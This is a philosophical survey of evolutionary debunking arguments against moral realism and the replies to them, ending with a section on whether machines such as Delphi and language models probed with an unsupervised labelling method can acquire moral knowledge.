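If moral beliefs evolved to help us resist temptation, as Joyce thinks, it is odd that selection produced a special kind of belief for cooperation. Someone who eats his winter stores in autumn also gives in to temptation, and he needs to believe that he has good reason to save food. Joyce also relies on evidence that children everywhere distinguish moral rules from conventions, but people in different places draw the line differently. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that Brazilians tended to judge some odd but private sexual acts immoral, while Americans found them merely unconventional.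 Such acts have little to do with keeping agreements.

Levy and Levy add that brain scans have found no region that is active in all moral judgements and only in them. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, selection could have adapted existing parts of the brain to a new use.

Isserow (2019), in *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, doubts that our ancestors needed moral beliefs to cooperate. She draws on the economist Robert Frank, who argues that emotions such as guilt can stop a hunter from betraying his partner. Guilt also has signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing, so people can identify trustworthy partners and choose them. Because people do better when others want to work with them (a form of social selection), guilt could have spread without anyone having a concept of duty. Joyce thinks that moral judgement requires language, but Isserow replies that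 language itself takes a lot of cooperation, so people must have been cooperating well before they could make moral judgements.

Street's version has different problems. She supports it with examples of beliefs that would have helped our ancestors, such as the belief that we have reason to help our relatives. Levy and Levy suggest that she has picked examples that suit her. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect future generations, though it is hard to see how these beliefs would help anyone reproduce. Few believe that it is permissible to kill one's stepchildren, though that belief might be an evolutionary advantage. Street can answer that culture and reflection have led us away from our basic tendencies. But the more of our morality she attributes to culture, the less she can explain by natural selection. Opinions about slavery and the position of women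 have also changed within a few centuries, much too fast for natural selection to be the cause.

The biological theories that Street mentions explain behaviour, not belief. One is kin selection. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

rB > C,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, both measured in reproductive success, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Ants behave roughly as the rule predicts, and nobody supposes that they believe they have duties to their sisters. Something more has to explain why humans think they *ought* to help their relatives.

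The debunker can retreat to the weaker claim that selection gave people an ability to pick up norms, along with some biases that make certain norms easier to adopt. Incest is the best example. Nearly every society forbids sex between some close relatives, but societies disagree about which ones. An inherited belief would probably vary less. An inherited aversion to sex with the people one grew up with could explain both the agreement and the variation, since each society would build its own rule on the same feeling. There is some dispute about whether this aversion exists.

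Levy and Levy think intelligent people would arrive at a rule against indiscriminate harm without help from natural selection, just as they learn to cover their heads in the sun. The comparison is not very good, because covering your head benefits you, while a rule against harm may stop you from doing something that benefits you. Still, people who get hurt have good reason to demand such a rule.

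Innate biases fit the evidence better than innate beliefs do, but they weaken the debunking argument, because a bias may have had little effect on what an adult believes after years of argument and experience.

It may be impossible to find out how much selection contributed to our moral beliefs, because beliefs don't leave fossils. Isserow argues that we lack the evidence to decide between histories of morality that would undermine moral knowledge and histories that would not. She doesn't think this protects the realist, because our ignorance might itself be a reason for doubt. If you had serious evidence that somebody may have slipped you the Napoleon pill, that would be reason enough to check the history books, even if you weren't sure.

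### If people learn their morality

Even if selection had almost no influence and people learned their moral beliefs from their society, the debunker could make the same argument about history. Street says that her dilemma is not specifically Darwinian, because any cause of our moral beliefs that has nothing to do with moral truth would raise the same difficulty.

Hopster sketches how this might work for the belief that people of all nations deserve equal respect. Selection may have given people empathy for their families and neighbours. As societies grew, people came to know more about strangers, argued with one another, and applied their rules more impartially. If this is the best explanation, people could have reached the belief without recognising a moral truth. Hopster adds that people took a very long time to reach the belief and still dispute it, which is surprising if they were recognising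 a truth. The realist can reply that some truths are hard to discover. Hopster thinks detailed historical research is needed to decide between these explanations, and doesn't claim to have done it.

Levy and Levy are less sure that the argument works for culture. People who learn from others can notice contradictions and ask for evidence, which has served them well in science and mathematics. Levy and Levy also suggest, following Huemer, that people who are good at finding the truth tend to gain influence and can then spread what they learn. But people also gain influence by inheriting land or commanding armies. For centuries many of the most influential people in slaveholding societies owned slaves, and what they taught about slavery was false if realists are right that slavery is wrong.

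Science also has checks that morality seems to lack. Koon uses reading to show that a skill can be reliable even if selection never favoured it. Writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a special ability to read. But if you write a message and a friend can say aloud what you meant, you have evidence that you can both read. If the realist had a similar test for moral beliefs, it would matter much less whether they came from selection or from culture. Naturalists such as Boyd think observation provides one. If they are wrong, and reason provides none either, then it is doubtful that moral beliefs are knowledge, even if none is innate.

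### Why a belief's origin might undermine it

A belief can have a strange origin and still be justified, so the debunker needs a principle that explains what is wrong with our moral beliefs. Philosophers have proposed several.

*The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2021) argues that Joyce relies on a causal principle that is widely thought to be false. Roughly, the principle is that a belief is unjustified if the facts it is about play no part in causing it. But you can know that the sun will rise tomorrow, even though tomorrow's sunrise can't have caused your belief.

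Others appeal to sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false. If natural selection would have made us believe that cruelty is wrong even if it were fine, that belief is not sensitive. But knowledge doesn't always require sensitivity. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, you drop a bag of rubbish down a chute and believe that it will soon be in the basement. You would have believed this even if the bag had snagged on the way down, yet normally you know that it will soon be there. The test is also hard to apply to basic moral truths, because many realists think these could not have been false.

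A third proposal is safety. A belief is safe if you could not easily have formed a false belief in the same way. Our moral beliefs seem unsafe because, as in Darwin's example of the bees, we might have evolved to think it a duty to kill our brothers. The biologist Jeffrey Schloss doubts this could have happened. He thinks that only animals much like us, with long childhoods and a lot of parental care, could evolve the ability to make moral judgements. If he is right, our beliefs may be safer than they look. But as Hopster points out, Schloss then has to accept that evolution had a large influence on them, which is a premise of Street's argument. Her argument also doesn't depend on how easily we could have evolved differently, because even if evolution was bound to produce our moral beliefs, a realist would still have to explain why they match the moral truths.

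Koon defends a different principle, based on calibrationism, the view that we should adjust our confidence to fit the evidence about how reliable we are. Suppose a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee that makes half of the people who take it hallucinate geese. On the way home he sees three geese in a field. Even if they are real, he isn't justified in believing that they are there. Nor can he argue that the drug must not have affected him because he is seeing real geese. He has to judge his reliability by independent evidence, meaning evidence that doesn't come from the ability in question. Koon's principle is that if the independent evidence suggests that your way of forming beliefs about a subject is unreliable, you are no longer justified in holding those beliefs.

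This doesn't lead to doubt about everything. We can't prove that our senses are reliable without using them, but Koon requires only that we have no independent evidence against them. The debunker claims that we have such evidence against our moral judgement, because natural selection shaped it to make us cooperate.

To show that this counts as evidence of unreliability, Koon describes a man called Pete who is given a clicking box and told that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which he has never heard of. When Pete learns that the box is a faulty metronome, he should stop trusting it, even though he still doesn't know what the fields are or whether they exist. Things made for one purpose are usually useless for most others, and Koon thinks the same is true of what selection produces, such as the heart, which pumps blood well but can't do arithmetic.

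Koon's argument is convincing if recognising moral truths has as little to do with cooperating as arithmetic has to do with pumping blood. A realist will deny this, because morality is largely about how to treat other people. Koon replies that we believe that only because of our moral intuitions, and that a realist who relies on them is like Alex relying on the geese he sees. But if we set aside all our moral intuitions, we also lose any reason to think that morality is *not* about cooperation. Koon would say that cooperation is then just one of very many things morality could be about, so we should give that possibility little weight. This is harder to accept for morality than for morphic resonance fields, because it is unclear what we would still mean by "morality" if we set aside everything we believe about it.

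Koon admits that the independence requirement is the least secure part of the argument. The philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects it and thinks we should weigh all our evidence together. On his view, the fact that torture for fun seems obviously wrong is still evidence after we learn where the intuition came from, though it may be weaker evidence than before.

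## Replies to the evolutionary argument

Natural selection gave people the ability to count and reason, and Euclid used that ability to prove that there is no largest prime number, which selection had not disposed anyone to believe. Many realists think that morality is similar, and that people have long since reasoned their way beyond whatever selection disposed them to believe.

### Correcting evolved beliefs by reflection

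Derek Parfit thought that selection favoured an ability to respond to reasons because it helped our ancestors form true beliefs about the world, and that we can use the same ability to recognise moral truths. William FitzPatrick has developed this reply in detail. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, quotes him at length before arguing against him. The reply goes roughly as follows:

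1. Selection gave humans general abilities to think, learn and feel.
2. People used these abilities to develop methods of inquiry with their own standards, such as proof in mathematics. Those standards now guide what mathematicians believe about primes.
3. Moral reflection has standards too. A woman who condemns the Taliban's treatment of girls can say that it is cruel, that it deprives the girls of important goods, and that it does so for an arbitrary reason.
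4. If these features do make it wrong, she believes that it is wrong because she has recognised what makes it wrong.
5. So selection is only part of the explanation for her belief, and moral facts are another part.

McKay agrees that reflection shapes our moral beliefs, and says debunkers have never denied it. His objection develops Street's point that we test moral judgements against other moral judgements. The woman can't use cruelty as a reason against the Taliban's practices unless she already thinks cruelty counts against an act. McKay traces such views to tendencies to form moral concepts and apply them to certain acts, and he thinks evolution shaped these tendencies.

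FitzPatrick also appeals to emotional experience, which he thinks we can train. McKay answers that our emotions are as much a product of evolution as anything else, and that we need moral intuitions to tell good training from bad.

McKay compares moral reflection to a scientist working with inaccurate data from incompetent assistants. Thinking carefully about the data won't make it accurate. The scientist could correct it using things he had learned elsewhere, but McKay thinks that in morality we have nowhere else to learn from. FitzPatrick complains that this kind of objection assumes our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. McKay says it assumes only that our starting points are probably misleading.

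The comparison works only if the data are bad throughout. A scientist with five thermometers can find a broken one by comparing it with the others, but comparing them won't reveal the error if all five read ten degrees too high. Reflection, like reflective equilibrium, can correct evolved beliefs only if enough of them were roughly right to begin with. McKay's reason for thinking they weren't is the evolutionary argument itself, so his answer shows that FitzPatrick's reply is incomplete but doesn't show that it is wrong.

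Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say that reflection starts from conceptual truths, such as that cruelty is wrong. McKay replies that understanding the concept of a mermaid is enough to know that mermaids have tails, but not that any exist. Likewise, if being wrong is part of what "cruelty" means, we can know that cruelty is wrong without knowing whether anything is cruel. This reply is less convincing for "torturing someone for fun", because people have done that. McKay thinks that a concept like this with nothing moral built into it could guarantee wrongness only if we could define moral concepts in non-moral terms. But one concept can guarantee another without defining it. Whatever is scarlet is coloured, though "coloured" doesn't mean "scarlet". McKay also objects, much as Evers and Streumer do, that error theorists understand these claims and still reject them.

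### Beliefs that selection would not favour

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer look for a starting point that selection did not supply. They defend a principle of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe. They argue that:

1. Careful thinkers find this principle self-evident when they reflect on it.
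2. Selection would favour people who care most about themselves, their relatives and their allies. Someone who gave strangers' children the same weight as her own would tend to leave fewer descendants.
3. So selection doesn't explain why people accept the principle.
4. The best explanation is that they have used reason to see that it is true.

They then use the principle against egoism, which selection can easily explain. This suits them, since both are utilitarians.

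Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, gives other examples, including kindness to small animals and concern for future generations. Debunkers usually argue that a belief would have helped our ancestors reproduce, and infer that selection produced it. This inference gives us no reason to distrust a belief that would not have helped them, and we can use such a belief to check our other moral beliefs. Scarfone (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction*, compares this sorting of beliefs to how scientists separate folk judgements from theoretical ones. Physicists, for example, don't give up on physics just because most people expect heavy things to fall faster than light ones.

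A debunker can answer that selection produced these beliefs indirectly. It may have given people sympathy for their families and neighbours, which they later extended to strangers and animals. Shafer-Landau accepts that this is possible but says the debunker has to show it for each belief. If the debunker simply insists that every belief, useful or not, must have some such explanation, her theory becomes untestable. Shafer-Landau's demand is fair, but he admits that it leaves realists dependent on what scientists discover.

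He also identifies a problem for Singer. The principle of impartial benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, Singer relies on the intuition that it is bad when a person is killed, which he doesn't think comes from our evolutionary past. But few attitudes could be more useful to an animal than a strong aversion to death. If we discard every intuition that selection can explain, we may know that everyone's good matters equally without knowing what that good consists of.

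McKay doubts that a belief is more reliable if selection didn't produce it. Abilities to recognise truths appear by chance, and they become common because selection keeps the ones that work. If something else produced a moral intuition, we have even less reason to expect it to be accurate. He thinks cultural origins don't make a belief more reliable either, because ideas spread through culture for reasons that have little to do with moral truth. A ban on contraception may spread because the people who accept it have more children. The belief that everyone should have equal access to education and property may survive because it makes societies richer.

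A realist could reply that some people accept equal access to education because they have heard good arguments for it, but we would then have to ask what starting points those arguments rely on. McKay thinks realists would do better to show that selection, or some other process, pushed our starting points towards the truth.

### Survival, pain and rights

A barometer often falls before a storm, though it doesn't cause the storm and the storm doesn't cause it to fall. Low air pressure explains both. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, explains moral knowledge in a similar way. He thinks the hardest question for a realist is why our beliefs about value match the truths about it, given that the truths don't depend on our beliefs and don't cause them. His answer is:

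1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, such as the belief that they should feed their children.
3. It therefore pushed them to value things that promote survival, and such things are often good.
4. So many of our basic moral beliefs are roughly right, and we can improve them by reasoning.

Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation, because a third thing, survival, connects moral beliefs with moral truths. Enoch compares it to Leibniz's theory of pre-established harmony, though Enoch's version doesn't need God. Leibniz held that God made mind and body match, like two clocks that keep the same time without affecting each other.

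Other realists connect our evolved moral beliefs to moral truths in different ways. Knut Skarsaune starts from the claim that pain is bad, which selection disposed us to believe because animals that avoid pain tend to live longer. Erik Wielenberg starts from the claim that creatures like us have rights. On his view, the mental abilities that enable us to believe we have rights also guarantee that we have them. If so, anyone who believes she has rights is correct, just as anyone who believes she can think is correct.

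These explanations assume some of the moral claims that the debunker has questioned. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, describes a patient who answers an optometrist's warning about his colour vision by pointing to a chair. The chair is blue, he says, and it looks blue to him, so he can't be colour-blind. Enoch seems to do the same when he says that survival is good. Enoch can reply that nobody can check all of their abilities without using some of them. But the patient could ask someone else what colour the chair is, whereas it is hard to find anyone whose moral beliefs did not also come from selection or culture.

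In *God and moral knowledge*, Crummett and Swenson object that even if survival is good, this doesn't seem to explain all our moral knowledge. They quote the philosopher Mark Linville, who suggests that a low-ranking wolf with moral thoughts would believe it had a duty to give way to the alpha male. If the pack's hierarchy helped wolves survive, the wolf could defend its belief just as Enoch defends ours. Survival might still be good for wolves, but many of their beliefs about who matters could be wrong. Humans have a similar problem, because what helps one group survive can harm another. For example, the belief that it is glorious to raid the next village may help the raiders survive, but it endangers the villagers.

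Enoch doesn't need all our evolved beliefs to be true, since reflection can correct some of them. The philosophers Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke raise a more basic difficulty. In an example that Crummett and Swenson quote, Neora believes in an all-powerful deity because its existence seems obvious to her. She then learns that she lives in a computer simulation whose designers gave everyone this belief because the simulation kept breaking down without it. She thinks that the deity, if it exists, had nothing to do with their decision.

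Neora could argue that she is reliable anyway, because an all-powerful being could not easily have failed to exist and she could not easily have failed to believe in it, so she could not easily have been wrong. But it would be unreasonable for her to keep believing in the deity on this basis.

Enoch could point out that nothing in Neora's story connects the deity with the designers' aims, whereas survival connects moral truth with selection. But suppose we change the story so that the designers make everyone believe that saving electricity is sacred, in order to keep the simulation running. Neora reasons that saving electricity is sacred, that the designers wanted people to save it, and that they therefore gave her a true belief. This argument has the same structure as Enoch's explanation and is no more convincing than her original one. If we find Enoch's explanation more plausible, that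 is probably because we are already sure that survival is good.

### Whether the debunker needs moral assumptions

Enoch may be no worse off than his critics, because Vavova argues that debunkers need moral assumptions too. They have to show that the moral beliefs that help people reproduce are often not the true ones. Most of us agree, because we think that morality is about more than having as many descendants as possible. But that is itself a claim about what morality requires. Vavova presents the debunker with a dilemma:

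- If we may assume some moral truths, such as that pain is bad, we can see that selection got some things right, and use them to correct our other beliefs.
- If we may not assume any, we can't tell whether useful moral beliefs and true ones differ, so we have no evidence that selection misled us.

She compares the second possibility to being asked whether two sealed boxes contain the same sort of thing. If you know nothing about what is in either box, you can't say whether their contents are likely to match.

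Someone might object that we can often see that a method is bad without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose you try to find out who the nineteenth American president was by drawing a name from a hat containing the names of 45 presidents. You have a 1 in 45 chance of getting it right. Shafer-Landau imagines someone who takes the figure for a trade deficit and tells you it is the exact number of fish in the sea. You can dismiss his answer even if you have no idea how many fish there are.

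Vavova would say that you know more than you think in these cases. You know that putting names in a hat has no effect on who was president, and that trade deficits don't depend on counting fish. To say that selection is likewise unrelated to morality, you would have to know something about what morality is. Koon's example of the faulty metronome is harder for her to answer, because Pete can reasonably stop trusting the box without knowing what morphic resonance fields are. Perhaps that is because his only reason to trust it was that somebody had told him what it was, whereas we already have some idea of what morality is about.

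Vavova acknowledges that her argument, even if it is right, doesn't show that our moral beliefs are true. If we may assume only that pain is bad, we are also far from knowing whether it is permissible to cause one person pain to spare five others.

Philosophers are still debating the evolutionary argument. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers* defends Street against Vavova's charge that her argument would lead to doubt about everything. Guzmán (2026) criticises both Street's argument and Joyce's.

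### Truths that could not have been otherwise

Justin Clarke-Doane has tried to make the debunker's worry more precise. Bogardus (2016), in *Only All Naturalists Should Worry About Only One Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, reports that in 2012 Clarke-Doane described it as, in effect, the worry that our moral beliefs lack sensitivity, meaning that they would not have changed to match if the moral truths had been very different.

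But many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been different. Tom might not have hit Sam, but if hitting him was wrong, Tom could not have done exactly the same thing, for the same reasons and with the same effects, without acting wrongly. On this view, asking what we would believe if torture for fun were permissible is like asking what we would believe if seven were not prime, because there is no possible situation in which basic moral truths are different and our beliefs stay the same.

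If basic moral truths couldn't have been different, we could have been wrong about them only by having different beliefs. Clarke-Doane therefore asks whether we could easily have had different, and so false, moral beliefs. He thinks that learning where a belief came from undermines it only if this gives us reason to doubt that the belief would have matched the truth in other situations, especially ones that could easily have arisen.

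Realists can use the evolutionary story to their advantage. If Schloss is right that only animals much like us could evolve moral judgement, perhaps we could not easily have failed to believe that we should care for our children. If that belief is necessarily true, we could not easily have been wrong about it.

Bogardus doubts that we can dismiss the question about different moral truths so quickly, because we can sometimes reason about impossible situations. You could not have been the number two, but if you had been, you would have been even and not odd. Similarly, it may make sense to say that if cruelty had been permissible, selection would still have made us condemn it. However, he agrees that knowledge doesn't require sensitivity.

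Some beliefs also seem to pass Clarke-Doane's test even though nobody should rely on them. Suppose a hypnotist picks the number 1,009 because it is her lucky number and makes a man believe that it is prime. The number is necessarily prime, and he could not easily have believed anything else, since nothing would have stopped her. But when he finds out about the hypnotist, he should stop trusting the belief until he has checked it.

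Clarke-Doane can answer that the test should include other beliefs that the same method might produce. If the hypnotist makes her next client believe that 1,007 is prime, that client will be wrong, because 1,007 is 19 × 53. But then the wider test must apply to morality too. The process that made us care for our children may also have made us care less about people from other groups, which most realists think is a mistake. Someone who knows this can't call evolved moral beliefs safe merely because the true ones were bound to appear.

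### Mathematics and perception

Some realists reply that the evolutionary argument, if it worked, would also undermine beliefs that nobody wants to give up. Shafer-Landau and Vavova both make this point about perception. If you could not assume that any of your beliefs about your surroundings were true, the reliability of your senses would look like a remarkable coincidence.

Debunkers have a good answer for perception. The truth of a belief about a cliff helps explain why the belief was useful. McKay says the same about simple mathematics and logic, since primates that were bad at them would have understood their surroundings poorly and died sooner. The mathematician's reasoning therefore starts from good data, even if her ancestors had no use for the theorem about primes.

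Clarke-Doane thinks this reasoning is too hasty when applied to mathematics. Suppose a man sees a lion go into a cave, and then another lion. Later one comes out. If he thinks that one and one make one, he may go in and be eaten. But his mistake is dangerous because there is still a lion in the cave, a fact we can state without mentioning numbers. Facts about lions explain why it is useful to be good at arithmetic, just as facts about children explain why it is useful to believe that we should feed them. If numbers exist outside space and time and cause nothing, as many mathematical realists think, they seem to have no more to do with our evolution than objective moral truths do.

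A debunker could accept this and give up realism about numbers too, and Vavova suggests that Street might be willing to. Or the debunker could appeal to Harman's observation that science needs mathematics but never needs a moral principle. Engineers, for example, successfully use arithmetic to build bridges. But mathematicians also seem to know a lot about some advanced mathematics that has no such use. If they do, people can know about things that have no effect on them. This doesn't show that our moral intuitions are as reliable as our mathematical ones, though, and people disagree much more about whether to eat meat than about whether a proof is valid.

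The argument might also apply to debunkers' own views. Street avoids scepticism by holding that moral truths depend on our attitudes. Shafer-Landau points out that she still has to work out *how* they do, and that selection may have influenced her thinking about that too. Debunkers also rely on principles about what we ought to believe. They can say that animals that ignored good evidence were less likely to survive, but that explains why following the evidence is useful, not why we ought to follow it.

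### Whether people can see moral truths directly

Bogardus argues that debunkers have not found the right principle to explain what is wrong with evolved beliefs. Many debunkers say that we could easily have evolved different consciences, for example if we had evolved to be like bees. But suppose someone has poisoned the world's water with a drug that ruins people's judgement, and a nurse gave you his only dose of the antidote at birth. You could easily have gone untreated, but your judgement is still good. Similarly, the fact that we could have evolved different consciences doesn't show that our actual beliefs are unreliable.

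Bogardus also denies that a belief has to be safe to count as knowledge. In his example, Smith walks into her office at 8:22 and reads the time from the world's most accurate clock. A radioactive substance nearby could decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22, but it hasn't decayed yet. If Smith had come in a little later, she might have looked at a frozen clock, but Bogardus thinks she knows it is 8:22.

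He then suggests an argument that he thinks debunkers should use instead:

1. Selection gave us the faculty that produces our gut reactions to right and wrong, and favoured reactions that were useful, whether or not they were accurate.
2. We could easily have evolved different reactions and formed different moral beliefs in the same way.
3. It is unclear whether we are in a better position to judge than people with those other reactions would be.
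4. So we shouldn't claim to have moral knowledge.

Bogardus compares this to having a thermometer that reads 70 degrees while a friend's reads 80. It would be arbitrary to trust yours just because it is yours. He says it would be equally arbitrary to trust yours if you had no friend with a thermometer but knew that yours could easily have read 80 in the same room.

Bogardus thinks this argument succeeds only if all our moral judgements depend on gut reactions or something similar. Rationalists deny that they do, and think people can see some moral truths directly. If rationalists are right, a person who sees such a truth has no more reason to doubt herself than someone whose friend insists that 5 + 5 = 55.

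However, people who had evolved like bees might also say they could *see* that they should kill their brothers. A rationalist can reply that they would be mistaken but that we can still have moral knowledge, just as sober people can know they are sober even though a drunk man may wrongly say he is sober. But Moore and Ross both thought they could see whether we should always do whatever produces the most good, and they disagreed. We need some way to tell moral insight from strong conviction, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't rely on other moral convictions.

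It is also unclear where this power of insight would come from. Bogardus says that it would be very surprising if naturalism were true. By a naturalist he means someone who treats the methods of science as the only basic sources of evidence. Such a person therefore has to choose between giving up moral realism, accepting a kind of insight that fits badly with her other views, and giving up naturalism. (Boyd's realism about natural moral facts is one way to resist, since Boyd thinks we learn such facts partly by observation.)

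### A creator who made moral beliefs reliable

Crummett and Swenson think that we should give up naturalism, which for them is roughly the view that only the natural world exists. If you know that a clock has stopped, you shouldn't trust it, even though it is right twice a day. But if you check a clock against your watch and they agree, you would normally conclude that someone had set it correctly, not that it had stopped at a lucky moment. Crummett and Swenson argue as follows:

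1. If there is only the natural world, processes that did not aim at moral truth produced our moral intuitions, which would be right only by accident.
2. We know many moral truths, such as that slavery is wrong.
3. If God exists, he knows the moral truths and could make our intuitions fit them, either by intervening or by setting up natural processes in the right way. It is easy to see why he might want to.
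4. So our moral knowledge fits better with God's existence than with naturalism.

This account makes moral truth part of the explanation of our beliefs, as Korman and Locke say a realist must. It would also help Neora if she learned that the deity had arranged for the designers to make her believe in it. McKay, a theist, agrees that this is the right way to answer the evolutionary argument.

A naturalist could say that we are more certain that slavery is wrong than that no lucky accident happened, so we should accept the accident. Crummett and Swenson think this might be rational, but that God would still be a better explanation. How likely this makes God's existence depends on how likely it seemed beforehand. Suppose someone puts the odds at 99 to 1 against, and thinks we would be ten times as likely to have moral knowledge if God existed than if he didn't. She should now put the odds at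 99 to 10 against, which is about a 9 per cent chance that God exists. Crummett and Swenson acknowledge they haven't shown that God exists.

Crummett and Swenson also have to say what God would want. We rely on our moral intuitions to judge what a good creator is like, even when it seems obvious that he would want people to know right from wrong. A creator who didn't care about moral truth could have given us false intuitions and made us confident that he wouldn't do such a thing. Crummett and Swenson could answer that everyone has to begin by trusting how things seem, but Enoch can say the same to defend his assumption that survival is good.

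Moral error is another difficulty for the view that God gave people moral intuitions so that they would know the truth. For much of history, many people saw nothing wrong with slavery, so any such intuitions did not prevent terrible mistakes. A theist can reply that God gave people only a few sound starting points, and that greed and custom led them astray, but must then explain how to tell which of our intuitions came from God.

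God's own moral knowledge needs explaining too. If moral truths depended on what God wants, it would be easy to see how he knows them, but they would then depend on what someone thinks or feels. Crummett and Swenson prefer to say that God by nature believes all truths, just as a man by nature could not become a tree. This allows morality to be independent of God, but it doesn't explain how he knows about it.

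If God did make our moral intuitions reliable, inborn moral beliefs could be knowledge. On Carruthers's reliabilism, a child could have this knowledge without having heard of God. But God need not have made moral knowledge innate. He could have given people only the ability to reason, as Locke thought, or a natural grasp of principles that they accept once they have some experience, as Aquinas thought. To find out which he chose, we would still need to study what children believe before they could have learned it.

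## How a machine could come to know moral truths

Evolution or a creator may have given humans some moral beliefs, or at least a conscience to form them with. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts with neither. It begins as a very large collection of random numbers, which engineers adjust repeatedly until the program is good at predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. Before this training, it can't form a sentence or a moral judgement.

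According to the repaired argument for innate knowledge, nobody can get moral knowledge from teaching, observation or reasoning. If so, presumably no machine can either, and a machine would have moral knowledge only if its designers could build in the knowledge humans are born with. But the forum author rules out teaching because a chain of human teachers has to begin with someone who wasn't taught, and this reason doesn't apply to machines, since their first teachers can be people. So even a nativist can accept that a machine could learn moral truths from us that it could never have discovered on its own.

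Knowledge requires belief, and some philosophers doubt that a program can believe anything. A program can at least have states that function like beliefs, leading it to treat a claim as true when it answers questions and draws conclusions. If these states are not beliefs, machines have no knowledge of any kind, whether of moral truths or of ordinary facts such as that Paris is in France.

### Principles that designers build in

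The most direct way to give a machine moral beliefs is to write them into it. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang et al., 2025) gives two reasons to doubt that this is enough. General rules such as "it is wrong to lie" and "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones" conflict when someone can spare his wife's feelings only by lying. Whoever writes the rules also has to decide which ones to include.

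They tried a mixture instead. They had already built Delphi, a program that predicts people's moral judgements, and they combined it with ten rules based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's theory of common morality. Given the description "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good", the combined program works like this:

1. It splits the description into parts, such as "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", and paraphrases the whole.
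2. Delphi judges each part and each paraphrase. It rates genocide as bad and achieving a greater good as good.
3. The built-in rules add their own verdicts, for example that killing is bad.
4. The program works out which verdicts contradict each other and looks for the overall answer that leaves the fewest contradictions. Here the answer is that the act is wrong.

Suppose killing is wrong, and a programmer who knows this includes a rule against killing for that reason. The truth of the rule then helps explain why the program has it. Crummett and Swenson say that moral truths also help explain moral intuitions that come from God, while debunkers deny that they help explain intuitions that come from natural selection. In this respect, a built-in rule could have a better claim to be knowledge than an evolved belief.

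The program's moral rules would still be only as reliable as its programmer's moral beliefs. An engineer in a slaveholding society might include a rule that requires slaves to obey their masters. The program would also need a way to apply its rules, since a rule against killing the innocent is useless if the program can't identify who is innocent.

Designers who want to copy whatever moral knowledge humans are born with face a further problem, because nobody knows what it is. The best evidence from newborns suggests, at most, a bias towards watching one ball approach or help another. An engineer could make a program learn faster from examples of help and harm than from other examples, but what it learned would still depend on the examples.

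### Learning from what people write

Delphi learned from examples. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe training the language model on 1.7 million moral judgements from paid online workers, a collection they call the Commonsense Norm Bank. When they tested Delphi on situations from the collection that it had not seen, it gave the workers' answer 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, then one of the best general language models.

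Delphi could also take context into account. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

The comparison with GPT-3 is not quite fair, because Delphi was trained on judgements in the same format. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-3 some examples first, its score rose to 82.8 per cent, so some of its earlier errors probably occurred because it had no examples of the kind of answer the researchers wanted. GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without examples.

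The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public soon found flaws in its moral judgments. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got racist and sexist answers from it, and even answers approving of genocide.

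To measure Delphi's biases, the researchers combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 claims, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3 per cent of them, but only 0.2 per cent when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right". Some of the errors in the first set may not be moral errors. The claim that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country is false if it is about North Korean law, and Delphi had no way to check whether it was about law or morality. But Delphi still made some errors when the claims were plainly about what ought to be the case.

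Most of the workers who supplied Delphi's judgements were white, educated Americans. Many people in India find eating with the left hand offensive, but Delphi labelled it normal there.

### Moral judgements without moral teaching

Jiang and colleagues concluded from GPT-3's low score that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tested whether a language model can do well without such teaching. They used four models that had been trained on general text but had not gone through the later stages in which companies turn a model into a helpful assistant.

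Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gets a model to label a set of moral claims as true or false without any human labels to copy:

1. The method starts with a few claims and labels them at random.
2. It takes another claim, such as "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat. What I did was clearly wrong", and proposes a label.
3. It scores the whole set of labels. The score is higher if the model finds each label probable given all the others, and lower if any labels contradict each other.
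4. It keeps the new label if the score goes up, and occasionally even if it goes down, so that the search doesn't get stuck. Then it repeats the process, sometimes changing labels it gave earlier.

The score is the sum of the logarithms of the labels' probabilities. If there are ten claims and the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 given the other nine, the total is 10 × ln 0.9, or about −1.05. If each label in another set has a probability of only 0.6, the total is about −5.11, so the method ranks the first set higher.

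On 2,024 examples from the Norm Bank, the ICM labels matched human labels at least 81 per cent of the time for all four models. Without ICM, the smallest Llama model did little better than chance.

Alizadeh and colleagues also used ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 scenarios written to fit several moral theories. (They give their sample size as 2,024 in the text and 4,096 in a table.) ICM worked best on everyday morality, where it raised one model's accuracy from 67 to 96 per cent and another's from 65 to 86. It worked worst on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. The same two models' accuracy on these rose from 49 and 52 per cent to 60, when guessing would get 50.

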